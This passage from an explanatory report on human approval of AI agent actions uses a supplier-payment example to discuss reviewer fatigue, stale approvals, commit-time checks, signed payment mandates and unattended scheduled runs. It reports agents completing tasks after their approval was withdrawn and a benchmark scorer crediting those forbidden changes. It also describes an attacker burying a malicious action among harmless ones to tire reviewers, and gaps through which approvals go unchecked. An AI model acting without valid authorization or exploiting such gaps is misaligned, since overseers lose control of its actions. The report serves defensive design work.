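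Turan tested this imaginary reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The actions included routine package installations, deployments to a test system and disguised commands that delete files. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A program gave each action a risk score, let the low-scoring ones run and sent the rest to the reviewer. Turan then varied the cut-off to see how many dangerous actions ran.

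| Requests before she tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she gets everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, sending everything to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending 64–72% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people, so the table shows what would happen if reviewers tired in exactly this way. The direction is plausible, since people who review agents' code comment less as they approve more, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026). But the numbers shouldn't guide anyone's settings, because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that reviewers take no breaks. Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early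 in a session.

In this model, sending the reviewer fewer requests makes the system safer only because the program's scores are better than chance. The actions it doesn't send her are mostly harmless ones that would have tired her before she reached the dangerous ones. If the program chose actions at random, sending everything would be safest, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of dangerous actions. A company with no good way to rank its requests would therefore save money by sending fewer of them, but more harmful actions would run.

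The curve can also go into the value formula. Suppose d starts at 0.45 and falls in proportion to r, with C = 25. Reviewing a possible $2,000 loss is worth $0.47 when the manager is fresh and is no longer worthwhile after the 38th request. Reviewing a possible $20,000 loss is worth $16.67 when she is fresh and still worth $2.27 when she is at her worst.

A trivial request then costs more than the time spent reviewing it, because while she is tiring, each extra request lowers the value of every later $20,000 review by $0.36. A pointless request just before twenty such reviews costs $7.20 in lost attention, over fourteen times the $0.50 for reviewing it. On a busy morning, the agent should therefore at least put the large payments first and leave the €60 phone bill until the end.

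An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer and C is 25, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the program sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it works 80% of the time under either policy. Someone who can email invoices to the company could try the same attack with a few dozen small, genuine-looking bills.

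Raising the cut-off therefore only delays such an attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on how many requests each person reviews in a given period, set separately for each level of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This seems better than letting the excess requests run without approval, which is what the attacker wants. To choose the limit, the company could plant bad requests early and late in the day and compare how often its reviewers catch them.

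### Fewer requests do not guarantee more care

Yan's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from shorter queues. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18-action day. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance and reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight of the requested actions run and sent people the other ten, including all seven that the user hadn't asked for.

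The people with ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, while those with 18 spent eight. The group with ten approved 46% of the overreaching actions, and the group with 18 approved 40%. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra time helped. A third group wrote rules in advance about what the assistant could do, and saw about 11 requests. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them, but this figure is harder to compare because each person's rules determined which actions they saw.

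Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. In Turan's model with C = 25, all three groups would not yet be tired, so the experiment doesn't contradict the idea that 300 requests are worse than 30. It does suggest that people approve many requests for reasons other than fatigue. Each request described the action accurately, and people may have found a $12 insurance policy useful even though nobody had asked for it.

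### What counts as a bad request

If reviewers disagree about which requests are bad, a company must decide whose answer counts before it can measure d. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement across the 125 actions had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Because the reviewers were personas of a language model, the result shows how much the instructions changed its answers, not how much people would disagree.

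People who work from shared criteria can agree quite well. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals used a written safety protocol to judge what phone agents had done. They gave the same label to 85% of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75. Trained experts with detailed guidelines reached 0.82 when they marked harmful steps for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025). In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators' repeated risk ratings of an agent's tool calls were identical 91.5% of the time.

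Yan's participants had no such guidelines and disagreed much more. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read recent bank transactions and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. None of these actions was part of the task. The participants were saying what they would allow, not judging whether an action broke a written rule, and a personal assistant can reasonably follow its user's preference.

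A company paying suppliers usually needs its reviewers to make the same decision about the same payment. If one manager always phones about a new account and another accepts a letterhead as proof, the decision depends on who is on duty. The company should write down which payments reviewers must refuse before it calculates d, or it will count differences of opinion as missed fraud.

### Checking a long task part-way through

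An agent can also ask less often by doing several steps between checks. This is efficient when the steps go well, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to place the checks so that a person spends the least time getting a correct result.

In an initial observational study, eight people used agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. They usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

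The model puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. She always spends time on that check. If all the steps since i are correct, she continues from j. If the first mistake is at step m, she inspects every step from i + 1 to m, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. The model then treats step m − 1 as the last verified step and plans the next check from there. With the same times for every step, the expected remaining time is:

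T(i, j) = u + P·M(j) + Σ E(m)·[(m − i)·v + w + (j − m + 1)·x + M(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and E(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. P is the chance that all the steps between i and j are correct. The times are u for a check, v for inspecting one step, w for explaining a correction and x for redoing one step. M(k) is the smallest expected remaining time from step k, using the best choice of next check, and it is zero once the whole task has passed. A computer can solve this by working backwards from the end of the task.

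Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps. The agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third, and 85% for each of the last two. Checking, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. The best plan is to check after step 2 and then after step 5. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3 instead, because the agent has to redo an unreliable step. This plan takes a calculated average of 7.5 units, excluding the time for explaining corrections, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

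In a test of the idea, 48 people from a university supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it. The time saved was about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

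Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, which favours checking along the way. The advantage would shrink with a better agent. In a simulated 16-step task, the model places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, if it gets 99% right. Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the total time, and extra checks mean extra interruptions, so people may have finished sooner without having much more free time.

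### Why the schedule fails for actions nobody can redo

The checkpoint model counts a mistake as lost time. That works when an agent puts the wrong item in a shopping cart, because it can remove the item and continue. But suppose the invoice agent reads the mailbox, matches an invoice to an order, chooses a bank account, sends the money and marks the invoice as paid. If it chooses a fraudster's account at step 3 and the check comes after step 5, the model counts only the time needed to redo steps 3 to 5. The first payment is gone, though, and redoing step 4 sends a second one.

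Giving the payment step a very long redo time would only partly fix this. The model would then place a check just before the payment, where the finance manager could catch the wrong account. But if the agent entered €42,000 instead of €4,200 in the payment call itself, she would see the error only after the payment had gone through, because in this model a person checks only steps that have already run. For an irreversible payment, she needs to see the exact call while the software is still holding it.

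A more reliable agent makes the problem worse, because the schedule drops the checks before the end. Suppose each payment has a 1% chance of being harmful, and a harmful payment would lose $20,000. With the other figures from the first example, reviewing a payment is worth about $89, but a schedule that minimizes time could let it run unchecked. Zhou and colleagues recognize that their model counts only time. They suggest that future work add other costs, and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. The company could use the model's schedule for reading and matching invoices, and require approval for every payment whose potential loss exceeds the break-even loss.

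## Whether the approved action is the one that runs

On Monday, the finance manager approves a €4,200 payment to the packaging supplier, scheduled for Friday at nine. She has phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account number, so it is a good decision. By Friday, the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice for €4,700 or changed banks again. She may have moved to another department, or the company may have started to require a second approver above €4,000. If the software checks only that an approval exists, it will pay in all these cases.

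The action that ran may have gone beyond what she approved. The software might save her decision as "pay the packaging supplier" and accept it for a different invoice, which can happen even if nothing changes between Monday and Friday. Or she may have approved the right payment, and then a fact she relied on changed. Comparing Friday's payment with the one she approved would catch a different invoice, but not an approval she withdrew on Wednesday, because the payment would be the same.

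### Seventeen flaws in three agent products

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first published in July 2026, Santos-Grueiro looked for both problems in security advisories, the notices vendors publish about flaws in their software. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect that the permission didn't cover. These rules, which Santos-Grueiro set before reading the advisories, excluded forged approvals, actions that ran with no approval, and errors in how software parsed commands. Seventeen advisories qualified: 13 for OpenClaw, two for the code editor Cursor and two for Claude Code.

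In 12 of the 17 cases, the problem could occur without anything changing after the approval. In two of these, the product's approval screen left out some of a command's arguments, so users couldn't see everything they were approving. In four, a saved approval, such as "always allow", covered more than the user had agreed to, for example the same command in another folder. In the other six, the action that ran differed from the approved one in some detail, such as the program, the machine or the version of a plugin.

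In the remaining five, the product kept accepting an approval after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the approved script or a stricter company policy. Vendors classified four of these five, and none of the other 12, as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which software checks a fact and then acts after the fact has changed. Testing only for changes between approval and execution would therefore have missed most of the flaws.

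The 17 advisories don't show how common such failures are. Most concern one product, and Santos-Grueiro classified them and left out four others that were open to different readings. The vendors have fixed all 17, mostly by checking one more fact when the action runs. But in the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, two widely used tools, LangChain's approval software and OpenHands (a kit for building coding agents), ran approved calls without rereading the approval policy or outside facts.

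### What agents do after an approval is withdrawn

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such a change by themselves, using five models and 18 tasks that made lasting changes to test services. The instructions allowed these actions only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how often agents completed the task without authorization.

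| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of its runs. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change. But even when the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, every model completed more than half of the tasks without authorization.

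A notice worked very well for the three most capable models. A status tool worked only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12. A company could reasonably send its agents such notices but can't rely on them, because an approval can be withdrawn after the agent last checks.

An agent may have no chance to check whether conditions have changed before a scheduled payment runs. In a test with LangChain's approval software, conditions changed while a call was waiting for approval. The software ran the saved call as soon as the approval arrived, without giving the model another turn. All 28 such calls ran without valid authorization. If the company's software saves a payment call on Monday and runs it the same way on Friday, the model can't stop it, however well it follows instructions.

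The company may not notice afterwards either. Santos-Grueiro modified three customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark so that each included a withdrawn permission. Four of the models made the forbidden change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit because the customer database ended up in the expected state.

### Checking at the moment of execution

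Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, a check at the moment the action takes effect. For the Friday payment, the software would need:

- an approval that is still valid and names this exact payment
- unchanged facts behind the approval, such as the supplier's account on file
- completion of any earlier steps, such as a second signature
- a match between the approved payment and the one about to run
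- a run that nobody has cancelled or replaced.

A single approval has to meet every condition on the list. Suppose the manager approves an invoice and the supplier then replaces it. Her deputy approves the replacement but withdraws that approval an hour later. Software that checks each condition separately could pay the replacement, because the manager's approval is still valid and the deputy's was for the current invoice, even though no approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro constructed cases like this for testing, and none of the 17 advisories describes one.

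The check and the payment also have to be a single operation, so that nothing can change between them. In tests on three small systems, all 12 unauthorized actions went through when there was no check. Nine went through when the software rechecked the affected record just before acting, partly because it checked too few facts and partly because some changes came after the recheck. None went through when the full check was part of the action. All three arrangements allowed the 12 legitimate actions.

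That perfect result shows only that the software applies its rules correctly, because the same rules determined what it refused and what counted as unauthorized. If the company forgets to list the supplier's account among the facts to check, the software will still make the payment even if the account has changed.

A single operation is harder when the company stores the approval and a bank moves the money. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and expires quickly. The company's approval service would issue it, and the bank would use it up as it makes the payment. If the manager withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. A very short expiry limits this risk but can stop legitimate actions. With 16 simultaneous requests for unrelated actions, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds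 and almost all within 300. Until banks support such reservations, the company can check the approval immediately before it sends the payment and accept a small gap between the two.

The check takes too little computing time to justify skipping it. In a process that took about 50 milliseconds, Santos-Grueiro's software took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorization program that applied the same policy. An agent can also continue its work after a refusal. In 12 runs of a coding test, the three most capable models lost permission to publish to a live system. After the software refused, they published to a separately approved test system in 11 of those runs, as their instructions suggested, and stopped in the other.

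### How Guarded Commits stores an approval

To compare Friday's payment with Monday's decision, the software needs a precise record of that decision. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe how to create one. Applied to the invoice agent, their design would work like this:

1. **Freezing the evidence.** A program separate from the agent records which version of the company's approval policy is in force and what its log of past approvals contains. It then saves the evidence that the policy requires, such as the invoice, the order and the proposed payment. The manager's screen shows this saved copy.
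2. **Binding the decision.** She approves, edits or rejects the payment. The software adds her decision to the log, along with her identity, the policy version and a hash of the payment. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If she edits the payment, the log stores hashes of the original, her edit and the result, and only the result may run.
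3. **Checking before execution.** A component called an adapter checks that the run passed through the approval its path required, that the decision belongs to the recorded policy and log, and that the payment matches the hash. If the software has reused an old decision or decided by rule, the adapter also checks that the policy allowed it.
4. **Paying or blocking.** If every check passes, the adapter makes the payment. Otherwise it blocks the payment, and the manager may get a new request.

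An approval becomes invalid if the payment changes after the decision or if the run takes a path the approval didn't cover. Each decision works only once per transaction. Only the adapter has the bank password, so the agent can't avoid the check by logging in to the bank's website.

The design has a gap when a payment is approved days ahead, because the adapter checks the decision against the policy in force when the process started. If the process starts on Monday and the company tightens its policy on Wednesday, the payment still goes out on Friday. The four checks don't cover a withdrawn approval either. The company could instead start a new process on Friday and reuse Monday's decision. Reuse requires the same policy version, matching evidence and proof that the reviewer's credentials are still good enough, so it would catch a new policy or a manager who has lost her authority. The company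 would still need to add a check for withdrawals.

Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions to estimate how much review work people could avoid by reusing earlier decisions. Reusing decisions only for exact matches would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72.0% of the reviews of writing suggestions. But among these avoided reviews, people had actually decided differently when they saw the same material again in about 4% of the code reviews, 32% of the translation reviews and 38% of the writing reviews. Some of them may have been inconsistent, or the matching may have ignored something that mattered to them.

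Using a rule to skip reviews could be worse. When a rule let short, low-risk translations through unreviewed, the result differed from the human decision in roughly 63% of the skipped reviews. These differences weren't necessarily errors, since many of the translators' edits may have been minor.

These are estimates from old records. The researchers didn't run the design in a live workflow, measure how much delay it adds or compare it with an existing product. The public records also contained no reviewer credentials, so the estimates leave out one of the conditions for reuse. The design can't correct a bad decision either. If the new account already belonged to a fraudster on Monday and the manager approved it, the software will still pay the fraudster.

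### What to bind in the Friday payment

The company should bind the manager's approval to the supplier, the destination account, the amount and currency, the paying account, and the invoice's number and contents. It should record her authority to approve and the policy rules that apply. The approval should work only once, within a set period, such as Friday from nine to five.

| What changes by Friday | New request? | Reason |
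| --- | --- | --- |
| The amount rises to €4,700 | Yes | She approved €4,200 |
| The supplier's account number changes | Yes | She hasn't checked the new account |
| The supplier replaces the invoice | Yes | It may charge for different goods |
| The company requires a second approver above €4,000 | Yes, to the second approver | Her approval is no longer enough |
| She loses her authority to approve payments | Yes, to her successor | The company no longer relies on her judgment |
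| She withdraws her approval | No, the payment stops | She has already answered |
| The company changes its travel policy | No | It doesn't affect supplier payments |
| The agent pays a different supplier | No | The packaging payment is the same |
| The company switches the agent to a new model | No | The software runs the saved payment, so the new model has nothing to decide |
| The payment runs at 9:20 | No | It is still within the approved period |

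The loss of authority is the most debatable case. Her decision on Monday was still a good one if she moved to marketing, but not if the company suspended her for approving false invoices. The software may have no record of which happened, and one extra approval request takes little time.

Tsipursky similarly argues in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, a November 2026 opinion piece, that a material change in the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions should cancel the approval. Tsipursky also wants explicit time limits and suggests five minutes for a narrow action. For a payment set up days in advance, the limit has to fit the planned date.

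A developer can add such checks to ordinary agent software. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a small test with simulated services in which Hong changed a delivery address after approval. Neither Hong's own system nor one built with standard tools and some extra code then carried out the approved action.

### When binding is too strict

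A simple way to detect changes is to give each record a version number and cancel an approval when the number changes. This can produce many unnecessary requests. Suppose the company ties its approvals for all twelve Friday payments to the version number of its whole accounts ledger. The first payment updates the ledger, which cancels the other eleven approvals. The manager approves those again, and the next payment cancels the remaining ten approvals. By the time all twelve payments have gone out, she has made 78 decisions (12 + 11 + 10 and so on) instead of 12.

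In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two approved changes to the same record together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. In other runs, the software refused 16 changes because an unread field in the record had changed. In a separate test, tying each approval only to the facts its action depended on avoided all nine unnecessary refusals.

Extra approval requests take time and may make the manager less attentive to the ones that matter. A reasonable rule is to tie the approval to a fact only if a change in that fact could have led her to refuse. The supplier's account number meets that standard, but a new delivery note in the supplier's record usually doesn't.

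She can also approve a range, such as any amount up to €4,200 to the same account. If the supplier then offers a 2% discount for early payment, the amount falls to €4,116, which the range still covers but an approval for exactly €4,200 would not. A range gives the agent some freedom over the amount, so the company should allow it only where a lower payment can't cause much trouble.

### Signed mandates for an absent buyer

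Sometimes nobody knows the exact purchase in advance. Suppose the finance manager wants the agent to buy a label printer when the price falls below €400, even if she is travelling. She can't approve a particular order, so she has to approve limits.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such purchases in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, puts the limits into signed digital documents called mandates. For the printer, the process would go like this:

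1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the acceptable printers and shops, and the other limits the payment.
2. Software that doesn't use a language model shows them to the manager, confirms her identity and signs them. Each mandate names a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief would need that key to use it.
3. When the price falls, the shop signs the exact order. The agent then signs closed mandates for that order and its price.
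4. The card provider checks the payment against her limits before it releases a payment token, and the shop checks the order. Ordinary code has to do these checks, and any limit that the code doesn't recognize counts as a failure.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also defines limits on the payment date, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. For example, an agent could have permission to spend up to €450 a week for at most 12 weeks, with a total limit of €5,000. These payment limits already allow repeated purchases, but the rule for lists of items doesn't yet support using one mandate for several orders.

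A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved these exact limits and that nobody has altered them since. Together with the closed mandates and receipts, it gives the parties evidence of what was authorized and bought. But AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign instead of the manager, and the shop then has to trust that company's claim that she consented. AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

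The signature doesn't prove that she understood the limits. Tsipursky makes the related point that face scans confirm who was present but not what that person agreed to. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent chose well. AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which planted text manipulates an agent, and treats every agent as a possible attacker. The limits cap the damage, but a manipulated agent could still buy a poor printer for €399.

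The buyer may also change her mind. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but its verification steps don't require anyone to check whether the buyer has withdrawn a mandate. The signature alone doesn't prevent a duplicate order either. The agent's software must not reuse a mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Card providers may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

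If the shop can't tell whether an order fits the manager's limits, it can ask her to return and approve the exact purchase. While she is on a plane, the agent has to wait or give up the sale.

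## What happens when a scheduled run finds nobody present

The invoice agent still starts at nine on a Friday when the finance manager is on holiday. It matches the twelve invoices to their orders and proposes the €4,200 payment to the packaging supplier's new account. The payment needs her approval, but she won't see the request today. What happens next depends on a setting that somebody chose, or left at its default, when setting up the task.

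### How agents come to run unattended

A scheduled run usually starts with a timed job, often called a cron job after the Unix program for scheduling commands. Some products can also start an agent in response to events. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that respond to new Gmail messages, Slack messages or activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes a similar email trigger for Spark, an agent in the Gemini app. An email trigger lets someone outside the company choose when the agent runs. A fraudster could email an invoice at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when probably no reviewer is at work.

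OpenClaw also wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default, in what its developers call a heartbeat. Each time, the software prompts the agent to read a checklist file and act on anything that needs attention. The agent can edit that file, so it could leave itself a task for the next heartbeat and continue towards a goal without anyone asking it to.

In the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues, agents very rarely scheduled their own work. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner told it to act autonomously. Heartbeats and cron jobs often failed to start, which may be part of the reason, but the agents didn't begin scheduling their own work after the researchers installed a version that fixed some of the bugs. The test used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may behave differently.

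Some developers already add safeguards for agents that manage their own schedules. Anthropic says a local task in Claude Code can change its own prompt or schedule only if the user starts the run by hand and approves each change. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's finished replies more strictly when nobody is present. If the user is typing, the system applies only fixed rules, because the user will read the reply. If a scheduled job or an email started the run, a language model also scores the reply for safety. This seems sensible, but the paper covers only one operator over 23 days and has no comparison to show that the stricter checks caught more problems.

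### What ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and OpenClaw do

In the four developers' documentation, the decisions made at set-up are mostly about the instructions, the schedule and the tools. Approval of particular actions, where it exists, comes during the run.

| Product | At set-up | During a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | The user describes the task, and ChatGPT confirms it | If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it |
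| Claude Code, cloud tasks | The user writes a prompt and chooses which connected services the task can use | A classifier decides most cases, and some requests wait for a person |
| Claude Code, local tasks | The user chooses a permission mode and can save approvals during a trial run | The run stalls on any request that the saved approvals don't cover |
| Claude Cowork | The user reviews the name, schedule and instructions, then clicks "Schedule" | If a tool is set to "Always ask", the run may wait or finish without the tool |
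| Gemini Spark | The user describes the task and its trigger | Some tasks may need confirmation |
| OpenClaw | Someone with administrator rights creates the job | Approval rules cover commands that the agent runs, but not commands written into the job |

ChatGPT's behavior is the easiest to predict. An action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, and if the payment does, the packaging supplier won't be paid until the manager returns. OpenAI advises users to check for a pending approval when an event-triggered task stops responding, so a stalled task may be the first sign that an approval is pending.

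In May 2026, Anthropic told users that its cloud tasks ran without approval prompts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, most now start in auto mode, where the classifier decides whether to allow an action, but a run still waits for a person if an action matches a rule that always requires approval or if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. By default, a task can use and make changes in every service the user has connected. To prevent payments without a person's approval, a manager who had connected a payment service would need to remove it from the task or write a rule that always requires approval for payments.

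She couldn't avoid the wait by writing "I approve all supplier payments" in the saved prompt. The agent carries out the prompt as its assignment, but Anthropic doesn't count it as consent for actions during the run. The trigger proves only that an authorized session on her account saved the text beforehand.

A cloud run can also end without making the payment and still look successful. Its history shows "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, while work that Claude couldn't complete appears only in the transcript. A company that relied on the history could learn about the missing payment from the supplier. A safer check after every run would be to compare the invoices due with the payments made.

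To keep local tasks from stalling, Anthropic suggests starting a trial run, watching for permission requests and choosing "always allow" for each. This lets the manager decide while she is present, but she bases her decision on that day's actions. If the trial includes only familiar suppliers and she saves an approval for the payment tool, a later run may pay a new account without requesting approval. She can review and revoke saved approvals on the task's page. Some tools don't offer "always allow", and a run that calls one of them stalls every time.

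Local tasks also run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. When both are true again, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed in the past seven days and discards anything older. A task set for 9 a.m. may therefore run at 11 p.m. If the manager's computer is off for two Fridays, the agent runs only once afterward, so its instructions should cover all unpaid invoices, not just "this week's". The app also skips a run if the previous one is still in progress, so a request left unanswered for a week could presumably block the next Friday's payments too.

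Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, which covers the company's agent for office work, leaves open whether a run that needs a tool set to "Always ask" will wait for approval or finish without the tool. Either is reasonable for a weekly report, but someone scheduling payments needs to know which will happen.

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because they may need supervision. It warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may not be able to stop an unintended action. A payment to a new account is a clear example of a task not to schedule.

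OpenClaw's approval rules don't cover every scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Cron*, a job can contain a command that the scheduler runs directly, without going through the agent. The approval rules for the agent's commands then don't apply, and the person who created the job has in effect approved every run. If the job prompts the agent instead, the rules still cover the commands the agent runs. When such a run has its own session, OpenClaw limits it to 60 minutes by default, so a run still waiting for approval at that point would probably end.

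### What silence costs

When nobody answers, the software can wait, cancel the action after a time limit, continue with the safe part of the task, or go ahead once the time allowed for a veto has passed. The best choice for the Friday run depends on how much a late payment would cost compared with a wrong one.

Suppose the manager is away for a week and all twelve invoices are due this Friday. The packaging invoice is for €4,200 and the other eleven total €18,000. Late payments cost 10% interest a year, and each supplier also claims €40, the minimum fixed compensation under the EU's 2011 directive on late payment. A week's delay then costs about €48 for the packaging invoice and about €523 for all twelve. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, a payment to it loses the full €4,200. Suppose also that the manager would discover the fraud by phoning the supplier when she returns.

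| Response to silence | What goes out on Friday | Cost if the account is genuine | Cost if it belongs to a fraudster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for her | Nothing | €523 | €523 |
| Cancel after a time limit | Nothing | €523 or more | €523 or more |
| Continue with the safe part | Eleven payments | €48 | €48 |
| Proceed after a veto window | Twelve payments | Nothing | €4,200 |

Holding the packaging payment costs €48 whether or not the request is fraudulent, because the real supplier gets its money a week late. Holding it is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1.1% (€48 divided by €4,200). With the 5% chance of harm assumed earlier for payments to new accounts, holding it prevents an average loss of €210. With the 0.2% assumed for known accounts, holding a payment of the same size would prevent an average loss of €8.40, which is less than the €48 cost. The company should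 therefore choose a response for each payment, even though many products apply one setting to a whole task.

A delay in approval does no harm if the invoice isn't due yet. If the agent proposes payments two weeks before they are due, the manager can take a week's holiday without paying any supplier late. Proposing payments early is probably the cheapest improvement available, and it needs no new software.

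### Waiting and cancelling

Making an agent wait for approval is technically easy. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes storing approvals durably so the agent doesn't have to keep running while it waits. Its example is an expense claim with a seven-day limit. If nobody has answered after four hours, the software sends a reminder, and after 24 hours it refers the request to a manager. When the limit expires, the workflow reports an error and stops without paying.

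With the same settings, the Friday request would trigger a reminder at one in the afternoon and go to the finance manager's superior at nine on Saturday morning, when neither of them is likely to be at work. The time limit would run out the following Friday at nine, just as the next run starts. Counting only working hours would prevent the weekend escalation. The company could also tie the time limit to the invoice's due date instead, and send the request to a deputy while there is still time to pay.

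A deputy helps only if she can do the same check, which requires the supplier's old phone number and the authority to refuse. The company then loses almost nothing by asking her. Without them, she may approve the payment on time but still send it to the fraudster. An approval that arrives after several days also needs the checks for intervening changes described in the previous section.

Cancelling an unanswered request keeps it from staying open for months or being approved by someone clearing a backlog. Anthropic takes this approach when a script runs Claude Code without an interface. If the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent's actions, the software ends the process, whereas normally the agent would stop and ask the user. A single block doesn't end the run, because the agent first gets a chance to find a safer way to do the task.

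If the process ends partway through a batch of payments, when the agent has paid five suppliers but hasn't yet marked their invoices as paid, the next run may pay them again. The company should record each payment as it is made and have the payment service reject a repeated invoice number. The same applies to automatic retries, since a scheduler that restarts the batch has no record of which payments went through.

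### Continuing with the safe part

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents and gives the example of a daily digest that a scheduler produces with nobody present. Before the run, the company fixes the available tools, the folder and the maximum number of steps. The agent must write the digest to a file and end its reply with a line that another program can read. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, runs out of steps or omits the line, the run fails visibly, and the scheduler can retry it or alert someone.

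The person who sets up the task, rather than Agentao during the run, separates the safe parts from the unsafe ones by giving the agent only what a digest needs. Jin and colleagues present this as an illustration and report no measurements, so it shows how to build such a run but not how often one fails or does something harmful.

A company could apply the idea to the Friday run by splitting it into two tasks. One pays invoices to known accounts, up to a fixed amount, and has no tool for adding a payee. The other prepares payments to new accounts and leaves them for the manager to approve. On the Friday of her holiday, the first task makes eleven payments and the second makes none. The agent's report should list the packaging invoice as unpaid, because someone who reads only that the payments are complete might close the invoice.

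The split depends on recognizing the unsafe payment. If somebody has already changed the supplier's account number in the company's records, the new account looks like a known one and the first task pays it. Some tasks can't be split. If an agent books a flight while the hotel is still waiting for approval, the traveller may be worse off than if the agent had booked nothing.

### Letting silence count as consent

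A veto window works well when the manager reads her messages and mistakes do little harm. If she is on holiday and doesn't respond, fraudulent payments go through along with legitimate ones.

Suppose she reads the notice half the time and, when she does, always phones the supplier and discovers any fraud. With a 5% chance of fraud, the veto window loses €105 on average, more than twice the €48 cost of holding the payment. For a known account with a 0.2% chance, the average loss is €4.20, so the veto window is better. The company could also release the payment only if someone has opened the notice. That would keep the payment on hold during most holidays, but someone may open the notice without reading it.

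A notice also needs enough detail for the recipient to decide whether to object. "Twelve payments tomorrow, total €22,200" omits the new account. Listing the new account first, with the old number beside it, gives her a reason to phone.

### Long delegations and short authorizations

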